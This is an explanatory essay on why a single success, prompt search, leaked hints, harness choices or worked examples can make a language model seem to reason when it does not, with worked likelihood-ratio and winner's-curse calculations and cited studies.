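# False positives in tests of language model reasoning: prompt search, leaked hints and the Clever Hans effect

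## Does one success prove that a model can reason?

Researchers test whether a language model, a program that generates text, can reason by giving it a problem in a prompt (the text it receives) and checking its answer. The elicitation asymmetry is the claim that a failed test shows only that a prompt did not work, while a success proves ability. Elicitation is whatever a tester does to draw a behaviour out of a model, including wording the prompt and choosing the settings and surrounding software. If the claim is right, testers have little reason to worry about false positives, which are successes wrongly credited to reasoning. A tester who tried forty prompts and reported the one that worked would have found the ability, and the other thirty-nine results would not be evidence either way.

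The argument is short:

1. A model that has an ability may fail a test of it because the prompt was bad.
2. A model cannot do what it lacks the ability to do.
3. So no number of failures shows that the ability is missing, and one success shows that it is there.

There is good evidence that bad prompts hide abilities, but one success does not prove that a model can reason. A model that gives a correct answer was able to produce that answer, though it may have done so without reasoning, for example by chance or by using a hint in the prompt.

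### Why a failure proves so little

The argument took shape among people experimenting with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The blog post *GPT-3* states it most plainly: a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". To demonstrate this, its author gave the model the title and byline of an invented short story and changed only the line above them. One version announced an award-winning story, and another begged the reader to enjoy an amateur's effort. The quality of the prose varied as expected, though the author judged it by eye. Other early users went further and argued that success proves knowledge. They compared this to an intelligence test, which a bored or hostile child can easily fail but on which hardly anyone scores high by luck.

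Cognitive scientists use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (what a subject does on a given occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies it to language models. The paper defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and collects cases in which the conditions were far from ideal. In a test of grammar, for example, a tester can show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask it to reply 1 or 2 to say which is better. The tester can also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking anything. This direct comparison often gives better results, which suggests that the question itself interferes with the model's performance. *Prompting is not a substitute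 for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) therefore proposes that a model's competence lies in those probabilities and its performance in what it does when prompted.

Testing people and models under unequal conditions can also hide a model's ability. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. When Lampinen put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

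The cleanest evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face, because researchers could look inside them. Nanda and colleagues showed that such a network can already contain a circuit that computes the answers by a general method while memorised answers still lower its test score. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds a perceptual case. A model may receive "strawberry" as three chunks of text, with no direct access to the letters, so a failure to count them resembles bad eyesight more than bad counting.

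All this supports the first premise but not the conclusion. Millière and Rathkopf compare the student who fails from nerves with one who cheats and passes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not prove the capacity absent. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers use this distinction between performance and capacity almost exclusively to explain away successes. People who argue from the elicitation asymmetry make the opposite mistake and use it only to explain away failures.

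### Which ability did the success show?

The argument is much stronger if it doesn't rest on a single success. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) state a version that they take to be the working view of machine learning practitioners. On this view, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, including the prompt and sampling settings, it reliably does the task across the queries that test for it. This definition keeps what was right in the asymmetry between success and failure, since a model that fails under one prompt may still succeed under another, and the word "reliably" rules out flukes.

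Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random from its vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any given string, including a correct proof of a hard theorem. If one success were enough to prove an ability, UNIFORM would have every ability that a text can display. UNIFORM "can" write the proof in the sense that it does so on some run, which Harding and Sharadin call the circumstantial reading of "can". But that reading doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the model will do with the next theorem.

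Harding and Sharadin also reject the version with "reliably" in it. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. Or suppose the prompt tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60. If it picks each whole number in that range equally often, it will be right about one time in eleven. It does no addition in either case. Requiring reliability doesn't fix this by itself, because they define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs. A strategy could put the correct answer in each prompt with an instruction to repeat it, and a model that can copy would then reliably "add", "translate" and "prove theorems".

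A success proves that the model had the ability to do whatever it did to succeed, because a model cannot do what it lacks the ability to do. The success does not show whether the model used the ability named in the report or instead copied, recalled, followed an instruction or got lucky.

GPT-3 enthusiasts had a prompt that was supposed to make the model recognise nonsense questions and reply "Yo be real" to them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, added three exemplars (solved examples placed in the prompt before the question) and the option of answering "I don't know", and published every question he ran. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to several easy ones. Davis also reran some of the questions with the original prompt, and those that had drawn "Yo be real" drew it again, so his changes probably didn't cause those replies.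 GPT-3 could evidently tell some questions from others. It is much more doubtful that it was telling sense from nonsense, although a couple of dozen questions are too few to settle this.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two conditions. A model's output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that does not. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The prompt that demands 57 fails the first condition, and the prompt that demands a random number fails the second. They concede that the test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input matters.

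A single success is enough to refute a claim that a model cannot be made to do something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety research, which must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. If a developer claims that no prompt will get a model to produce a certain harmful text, one prompt that does so refutes the claim, regardless of how the model arrived at the text. A single success is not enough to prove that a model can reason, because that claim is about how the model arrived at its answer.

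### What one success is worth

How far a success should move anyone depends on how often it would have happened without the ability. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(success given ability) / P(success given no ability)

Suppose that a model with the ability succeeds 90% of the time and a model without it 20% of the time. A success is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the model has the ability, so seeing one multiplies the odds that it does by 4.5. Somebody who started at even odds should now think the ability about 82% likely, which is well short of proof. When the two rates are equal, a success provides no evidence either way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour, noting that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish between them.

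The same numbers reverse the elicitation asymmetry, making a failure stronger evidence than a success. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, so it divides the odds by eight, while a success multiplies them by only 4.5. In general, if *a* is the success rate with the ability and *b* is the lower rate without it, a success is stronger evidence than a failure when *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* + *b* < 1.

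So the early users of GPT-3 were right about tests that a model is very unlikely to pass by luck, such as questions with an enormous number of possible wrong answers. Suppose that prompts are fickle, so that a model with the ability succeeds only 30% of the time, and that a model without it would succeed once in a thousand tries. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 300, while a failure lowers them by less than a third. A success on a question with two options is much weaker evidence, because a guess is right half the time. In an example from Millière and Rathkopf, a model had to choose between "jars" and "glow sticks" to fill a gap in a sentence, and it preferred the wrong word until it had run more internal computing steps. They take its eventual success to reveal a latent competence, but a tester who adds steps until the preference flips will always end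 on the right word. The rise in that model's scores across whole benchmarks is better evidence.

Prompt search, which means trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best, makes a success weaker evidence of ability. If a tester ran ten prompts on one item and reported only that a prompt had worked, the relevant probability is that of at least one success in ten. For a model with the ability, this is 1 − 0.1^10, or almost 1. For a model without it, it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. The ratio falls to about 1.1, which raises a prior probability of 50% to only about 53%. The tester's report is true, but it provides almost no evidence that the model has the ability.

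This calculation assumes that, once we know whether the model has the ability, the result of one prompt doesn't help predict the result of another. Real prompts for one item are often near-copies that succeed or fail together. If all ten always gave the same result, they would amount to one try, and the ratio would return to 4.5. Most searches presumably fall between these two cases. A search can also weaken the evidence more than independent tries would, for instance when the tester rewrites each prompt to steer the model away from the answer it has just given.

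If the tester reports all ten results, one success and nine failures, then at the original success rates of 90% with the ability and 20% without it, the record counts against the ability by about 30 million to one. A defender of the asymmetry can fairly object that 90% is far too high for a model whose success depends so heavily on its prompt. With rates of 30% and 20%, the record still counts against the ability, but only by about two to one. With 30% and one in a thousand, it favours the ability by about 12 to one. The failures always carry some information, and how much they matter depends mainly on how easily a model could succeed without the ability. The number of tries therefore belongs in the report. The informal *GPT-3* post is a decent example, because it discloses that 4 of 24 runs produced something other than a story and were left out.

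Testers seldom state how often a model would succeed without the ability being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* holds that the success rate with the ability has to come from a positive control, a reference model known to have it. By the same reasoning, the success rate without the ability has to come from a model that lacks it, or from a rerun in which the ability could not help.

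### Many fresh items, one fixed prompt

The best defense of treating successes as evidence of reasoning is that researchers usually run the same prompt on hundreds of items rather than rest their case on one. A fixed prompt can tell the model to work step by step or check its arithmetic, but if it contains no information about a particular item, that item's answer has to come from what the model does with the item.

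The arithmetic strongly supports this reply. On a test of twenty fresh items with a pass mark of fifteen, a model that has the ability, and gets each item right with 90% probability, passes about 99% of the time. A model that lacks it, and gets each item right with 20% probability, passes fewer than twice in ten million attempts. If the tester tries ten prompts on the same twenty items, the chance that at least one lets an incapable model pass is at most ten times as large, however similar the prompts are. A capable model is still more than 500,000 times as likely to pass, and after a thousand prompts it is more than 5,000 times as likely. Prompt search also inflates the winning prompt's average score, but it rarely turns guesses into fifteen right answers out of twenty.

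This argument is weak because it assumes that a model without the ability guesses afresh on each item. If every item contains a feature that reveals the answer, a model that responds to this feature will get all twenty right. The success rate without the ability is then close to 1, so another thousand items of the same kind add no evidence of the ability. Memorised items cause the same problem, which is why the items have to be fresh. A fixed prompt may also contain the method of solution, in which case success shows that the model can follow the method but not that it could find one. Success across many items therefore rules out luck and a prompt that leaks individual answers. To rule out a shortcut, the tester must change the items, as in Harding and Sharadin's test. Even then, a determined defender of the asymmetry can always attribute a failure on the changed items to the prompt.

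### The model, or the model plus its software?

Even if the success is genuine and nothing leaked, it may be unclear what succeeded. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without stating how the tester elicited them, is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain multi-step tasks shifted the results much more than changing the model version did.

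GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, makes a hard case. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score measures how economically a player acts by comparison with people, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives Astra a best score of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can see. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.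 ARC Prize ran each at six settings of reasoning effort, on games that it does not fully publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six scores, but the worst is 96.7%, so selection explains very little of the result. The harness explains a great deal of it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. That row is also rather puzzling, since without reasoning effort there should be little private reasoning to preserve. The article adds that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the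 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated it.

OpenAI had already argued that the harness was to blame for Sol's low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game anew at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra also support it. Sol's low scores are a good example of a failure that came partly from the conditions of the test.

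There is no good reason to think the 99.9% is a false positive. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves what the model has itself seen and worked out during play, and it holds no solutions to the games. The earlier reply about item-specific information therefore applies in full. The software is also not enough on its own, since Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same settings, though on the public games. Even the 62.7% needs explaining, since OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the benchmark.

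It is less settled what the two scores measure. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory management its developer built for it. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models, but there is a case for using the adapter score to compare a model with people, because the people who played these games could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Harding and Sharadin would treat scaffolding as part of the model only to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations. ARC Prize varied the harness, so by their rule the harness is a background condition, and the higher score counts as evidence of what Astra itself can do. They also accept that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model, but nobody has said exactly how complex it has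 to be.

In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. The human players had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. For the main result, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize credits the model, on OpenAI's launch page, with a step change in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. That seems a reasonable reading of both columns, provided that anyone who cites 99.9% also mentions that Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, and that it scored 62.7% with only its own notes.

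## How much does choosing the best of many prompts inflate a result?

The winning prompt's score in a prompt search is usually too high, because the prompt that does best on a limited set of items tends to do so partly by luck. This bias is called the winner's curse. The search also uses labelled items (items whose correct answers the tester knows). A report that a model learned a task "from five examples" is misleading if the tester used hundreds of other labelled items to choose the prompt. Testing the winning prompt on fresh items corrects its score but not the claim about five examples.

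### The size of the winner's curse

Equally good prompts will still score slightly differently on any particular set of items, because each happens to suit some items better than others. A tester who reports the highest score is therefore probably reporting a lucky one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this to social scientists who use language models to label texts. They stress that the bias comes from choosing a prompt and measuring its performance on the same items, so it can appear even when the model's parameters stay fixed.

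In a simple case the bias is easy to calculate. Let *K* prompts all have the same true accuracy *p*, meaning the share of items that each would get right over an endless supply of similar ones. If the selection set (the labelled items used to choose the prompt) contains *n* items, a prompt's score misses *p* by a random error with standard deviation

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the errors are roughly normal and independent of each other, the best of the *K* scores is too high, on average, by

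*s* × *m*(*K*)

where *m*(*K*) is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50.

If a tester tries 50 prompts on 100 items and the true accuracy is 60%, then *s* = √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The inflation is 4.9 × 2.25, or about 11 points, so the tester would typically report 71% for a model that gets 60% right. The table gives the inflation in points for other searches, also with a true accuracy of 60%. The normal approximation is rough for 16 items.

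| Prompts tried | 16 items | 100 items | 256 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 21.6 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

The number of test items affects the inflation more than the number of prompts does. Quadrupling the items halves the inflation, whereas going from 50 prompts to 100 on a 100-item test adds only about 1.3 points. Even searching 1,000 prompts would inflate the score by only about 16 points, so prompt search alone cannot make a weak model look nearly perfect on a test of reasonable size.

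However, choosing the best of many prompts can make a guessing model look slightly competent. If a model guesses at random on 100 two-option questions, the best of 50 prompts will score about 61%. A standard significance test that ignores the other 49 prompts gives a chance of about 2% of guessing 61 or more correctly, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that the model can do the task.

### Why the inflation is usually smaller

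Eleven points is close to the worst case for 50 equally good prompts, because it assumes their errors are independent. In practice the tester runs all the prompts on the same items, and an item that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others, so the prompts' scores tend to be too high or too low together.

To see how this reduces the inflation, split each prompt's error into a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. If the selection set happens to contain many easy items, every score goes up by the same amount. This shared part has no influence on which prompt wins, and it averages to zero over repeated tests. Only a prompt's own part of the error can carry it past its rivals. If the correlation between the errors of any two prompts is *r*, the standard deviation of the own part is *s*√(1 − *r*), and the inflation becomes

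*s* × √(1 − *r*) × *m*(*K*)

At a correlation of 0.75 the square root is one half, so the inflation in the example falls from 11 points to about 5.5.

A correlation of 0.75 is easier to picture as a rate of disagreement, meaning the share of items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Two unrelated prompts that are each right 60% of the time would disagree on 48 items in 100. At a correlation of 0.75, they would disagree on only 12. A tester who keeps the result for every item can count these disagreements. If *d* is the share of items on which a typical pair of equally good prompts disagrees, and *n* is the number of items, each prompt's own part of the error is √(*d*/(2*n*)). For 12% disagreement and 100 items, this is about 2.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.25 gives 5.5 points again.

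Prompts also differ in how good they really are, and then the winner deserves some of its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much by adapting an equation that animal breeders use to predict how far a selected parent's advantage will carry over to its offspring. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and *e* that of their own errors. On average, the real part of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

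*t*²/(*t*² + *e*²)

If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and *e* is 2.4 points, as in the last example, the best of 50 prompts will score about 8.7 points above the average prompt. About 5.2 of those points are a real improvement over the average prompt, and the other 3.5 are luck, so the score overstates how much better the chosen prompt is.

### What happened when programs did the searching

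Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops where a language model rewrites its own instruction. In each generation, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores these on the same selection set every time and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Over 20 generations, the loop tries 80 versions. Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's score on the selection set with its accuracy on 600 held-out items, which played no part in choosing it.

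The main study tested two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. Its hypotheses were fixed in writing before the first run. TREC-50 involves sorting questions into categories, and Banking77 does the same with bank customers' requests. GSM8K, a set of math word problems, is the only task that requires reasoning in several steps.

With 16 selection items, the final selection-set score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

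The theory predicted the average well but individual settings badly. Hu and Tang predicted that the selection set would overstate the gain by 9.0 points for instructions that a loop accepted in the first generation with 16 items, and the actual figure was 9.1. On Banking77 alone they predicted 7.0 points and found 12.9, though from only a handful of cases. The calculation no longer strictly applies after the first generation, because the loop reuses the same items. An instruction that won partly by luck is also harder for later ones to beat, which may stop the loop from accepting worse versions but may also make it reject better ones. Hu and Tang could not establish how strong this effect is.

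Their other hypotheses fared worse:

- They expected a larger selection set to lead to better instructions. It did on TREC-50, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256. It did not on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.
- In exploratory runs on Banking77, loops with few selection items had made the instruction worse. In the main study they left held-out accuracy about where it started, 0.6 points lower on average, while the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points.
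- They expected stricter rules for accepting a new instruction to help. One rule demanded a gain large enough to be credible in the light of earlier runs, and another chose the best version on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, loops with these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below loops that accepted any improvement, and neither difference was significant overall.

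It is not very surprising that the stricter rules failed. A rule that rejects prompts that scored well by luck will also reject some good ones, and splitting a 16-item set in half leaves only eight items in each half. Because stricter rules do little to improve the search, researchers have to correct for the inflation when they report the result.

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two prompt optimisers (programs that search for good prompts). GEPA has a model analyse its failures and rewrite the instruction, and MIPROv2 creates a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them. The table gives average gains in percentage points for a selection set of 16 items.

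| Search | Task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction | TREC-50 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA | TREC-50 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, starting from its own best program | TREC-50 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
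| GEPA, starting from its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The first two rows average only four runs each. Hu and Tang added four more to each after seeing the results, and over all eight runs the overstatement was 16.3 points on TREC-50 and 11.5 on Banking77. The overstatement was smaller for MIPROv2, at most about 7 points. But on Banking77 its prompts were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their selection-set scores implied a gain of 5.

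GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these results do not cast doubt on those gains. The small selection set also seems to have distorted GEPA's measured gains more than it worsened the prompts GEPA found. In longer runs on TREC-50, GEPA gained 18.5 points on held-out items when it selected prompts using 16 items and 19.0 when it used 256. MIPROv2 found better prompts with the larger set, and its real gain on TREC-50 rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

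Hu and Tang recommend setting aside 64 items that the loop never uses for selection, and scoring the starting and final instructions on them. This removes the average bias from the reported gain and takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses to evaluate its candidates. A single estimate is still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains. Reliably measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred fresh items.

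### When one system gets more tries than another

The winner's curse distorts comparisons because it inflates the score more for whichever system had the larger search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two equally good systems on 500 items. Every prompt for either system had a true accuracy of about 59.6%. One team reported the best of 50 prompts, which was 4.0 points too high on average, and the other reported the best of three, which was 1.5 points too high. The first team's system therefore appeared to lead by 2.5 points and came out ahead in 94% of the simulated comparisons. When both teams tried three prompts, it came out ahead in 48%.

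These simulations tested both systems on the same items. This is normally good practice, because luck in the choice of items affects both scores and largely cancels out. Here it made the false result more consistent by removing much of the noise that might have hidden the advantage of a larger search. When Xu and colleagues gave each system its own items, the system with more prompts won between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the sizes of the two searches.

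Their remedy, SIREN, starts after the search has finished:

1. The tester freezes a shortlist of the prompts that the search produced, and takes a pool of labelled items that the search did not use.
2. The tester divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each shortlisted prompt receives a weight according to its score on the scoring half, so that better prompts count for more.
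4. The tester applies these weights to the prompts' scores on the held-out half and adds up the results, which gives one estimate of accuracy.
5. The tester repeats this with other random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and averages the estimates.
6. To find the margin of error, a program randomly changes how much each item counts, 2,000 times over, and records how far the result moves. This takes account of the fact that an item can affect both the weights and the held-out scores.

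In the simulations, this reduced the bias to between −0.3 and +0.1 points, however many prompts the first team had tried. Each division uses separate items to set the weights and to measure accuracy, so luck on the first group can't inflate the score.

However, the estimate describes a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, favoring those with higher scores, rather than the single best prompt. In the main experiments, each prompt's chance of being picked was proportional to *e* raised to its score, with the score written as a number between 0 and 1. In a shortlist of two prompts that score 40% and 30%, the chances are about 52% and 48%. This is close to averaging the whole shortlist, whereas most people who search for a prompt intend to use the best one.

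Xu and colleagues compared ways of reporting results on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using eleven openly available models. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the accuracy of their weighted rule. Much of that difference may not be inflation, because the weighted rule is close to an average of the shortlist, and the best prompt on a shortlist is usually better than that. When they compared each method with the accuracy it is supposed to estimate, reporting the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. The shortlists held only six or ten prompts and the pools more than 1,000 items, and the formula also predicts little inflation under those conditions.

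SIREN's guarantees are also limited to choosing from a shortlist of prompts that the search has already produced. Xu and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. The guarantees also don't cover simply picking the top scorer. When two prompts were close in quality, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. A tester who wants the accuracy of one particular prompt can measure it more simply and directly on a single untouched held-out set.

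### Labels that the example count leaves out

Even an unbiased score can support a false claim about how little help the model had. Much of the early excitement about GPT-3 concerned few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a handful of exemplars before doing the task. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers usually chose the prompt using many more labelled items. GPT-3's developers, for example, had tried different phrasings and numbers of exemplars to improve its accuracy on a validation set. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, in which the tester chooses the prompt using only the few exemplars.

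Perez and colleagues measured the difference on nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. They used LAMA, a test in which a model completes statements of fact, such as where Dante was born. LAMA covers 41 relations, and they had about 12 candidate prompts for each. They gave the models five examples and chose among the prompts in two ways. In cross-validation, they put four examples in the prompt, measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been the fifth. In the second method, based on minimum description length, the model predicted each example from those before it. They averaged the results of both methods over all 120 possible orders of the examples.

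Neither method worked well. The prompts they chose were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt from held-out accuracy, as earlier researchers had. Choosing from the exemplars alone closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases it lowered accuracy by about 13%.

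Part of the 5 to 7 points may itself come from the winner's curse. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 test items, and if they used the same items to pick the best prompt, its score is somewhat too high. This effect is probably small, because the prompts differed widely in real quality.

LAMA tests factual recall rather than reasoning, so the gap may be a different size in reasoning tests, but the same objection applies. If a tester uses 500 labelled problems to find a prompt that works with five exemplars, the model may well solve new problems at the reported rate. The tester should still report using 505 labelled problems, and a fair comparison would be with methods that could also use all 505.

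The kind of search determines how much those hidden labels can contribute. Picking one of 12 ready-made prompts conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, less than the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The model can learn little from the labels this way, though the prompts may already contain a good deal of their writers' knowledge. An optimiser that uses the model's mistakes to rewrite the instruction can pass on far more, including rules that hold only for the items in that test.

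### Is a gain on held-out items real?

Defenders of prompt search can reply that the winner's curse is a problem with how results are scored. If a prompt does better on items that weren't used to choose it, the model really does perform better with that prompt, no matter how many other prompts failed.

This is correct, and some of the confirmed gains are large. Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC-50's held-out items after starting from a one-sentence instruction. At least 90% of the final gain came from the first round of rewriting, so the gain didn't depend on a long search for a lucky prompt. The original instruction was poor and had hidden some of the model's ability.

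A held-out set no longer gives an unbiased score if the tester dislikes the result and changes the prompt, because the tester has then used the set to select a prompt. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues divide the labelled items into three parts. The tester uses 10 to 20% to write and revise prompts freely, 40 to 60% to compare a fixed list of candidates, and 20 to 30% to measure the winner once. With 500 labelled items, the parts might contain 75, 275 and 150. The final score is then unbiased, but with 150 items its standard error is still 4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 60%.

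Confirming a gain on held-out items also doesn't show what improved. Held-out items usually contain the same shortcuts as the items used to select the prompt, and the prompt may even have improved only the format of the answers. If the scoring program accepts only "12" and the model has been writing "twelve", a prompt that asks for digits will raise the score on any number of fresh items, though the model's arithmetic is no better.

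### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

Strict scoring may explain much of language models' reputation for being sensitive to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They traced much of the variation between templates to the scoring. Some methods reject correct answers that don't match the expected wording exactly, and others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the given options without looking at what it would write. They conclude that modern models are more robust to the choice of template than researchers had believed.

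Other recent papers still treat sensitivity as an established fact, but much of the evidence they cite is old. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes models as extremely sensitive to small changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning, and cites studies from 2021 to 2024 in its review of the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instruction changed which models scored highest. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews similar findings on punctuation and layout. It also includes an encouraging result from 2024, that models able to read very long prompts became much less sensitive to the order of the examples when the prompt contained hundreds of them.

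In newer experiments by Hu and Tang, the effect of rewriting an instruction varied by task. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote an instruction that already worked well, accuracy on TREC-50 fell by 14 points on average. On Banking77, 45% of the rewrites improved accuracy, but only 5% improved it by more than 2 points. The rewrites could change the instruction's content as well as its wording, so they are a harsher test than paraphrases. Neither this study, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, nor the 2025 study by Hua and colleagues settles the question for the leading models of 2026.

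Lower sensitivity to prompts would not necessarily reduce the winner's curse. If all the prompts are about equally good, nearly all of the winner's lead is luck. The size of that lead depends on how often the model gets an item right with one prompt and wrong with another. Two prompts can both score 60% even if this happens on 12 items in 100, so average scores don't show it. The winner's curse disappears only if the model gets the same items right with every prompt.

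Qwen3.5-4B already solved about 95% of GSM8K problems with the original prompt, and rewriting the instruction with GEPA brought no real improvement. Yet on the 16 problems used to select the prompt, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points, equivalent to one more correct answer.

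## Do worked examples in the prompt do the reasoning?

Worked examples can supply much of the reasoning when they solve the same kind of problem as the question, because the model can copy their steps and change the names. In experiments from 2024, the success rate on a household planning test fell almost to zero when the examples came from a different kind of task. But those experiments had flaws, and the best models of 2025 and 2026 solve much harder planning problems with examples from unrelated domains.

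### How a model can copy a plan

AlfWorld is a text game in which the player types commands to move around a house and handle objects. Testers often give a model two solved games and then a new one. The games below come from *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Solved game: put an apple on the side table | New game: put a spray bottle on the toilet |
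|---|---|
| go to garbagecan 1 | go to cabinet 2 |
| take apple 3 from garbagecan 1 | take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2 |
| go to sidetable 1 | go to toilet 1 |
| put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1 | put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1 |

The plan is the same in both games except for the names. The model also has to find the spray bottle, since the player sees what is in a place only after getting there. But exemplars usually include a search routine too. In a longer version of the apple game, the player opens the fridge, checks the tables and counters one by one, and keeps looking until they find the apple in the garbage can.

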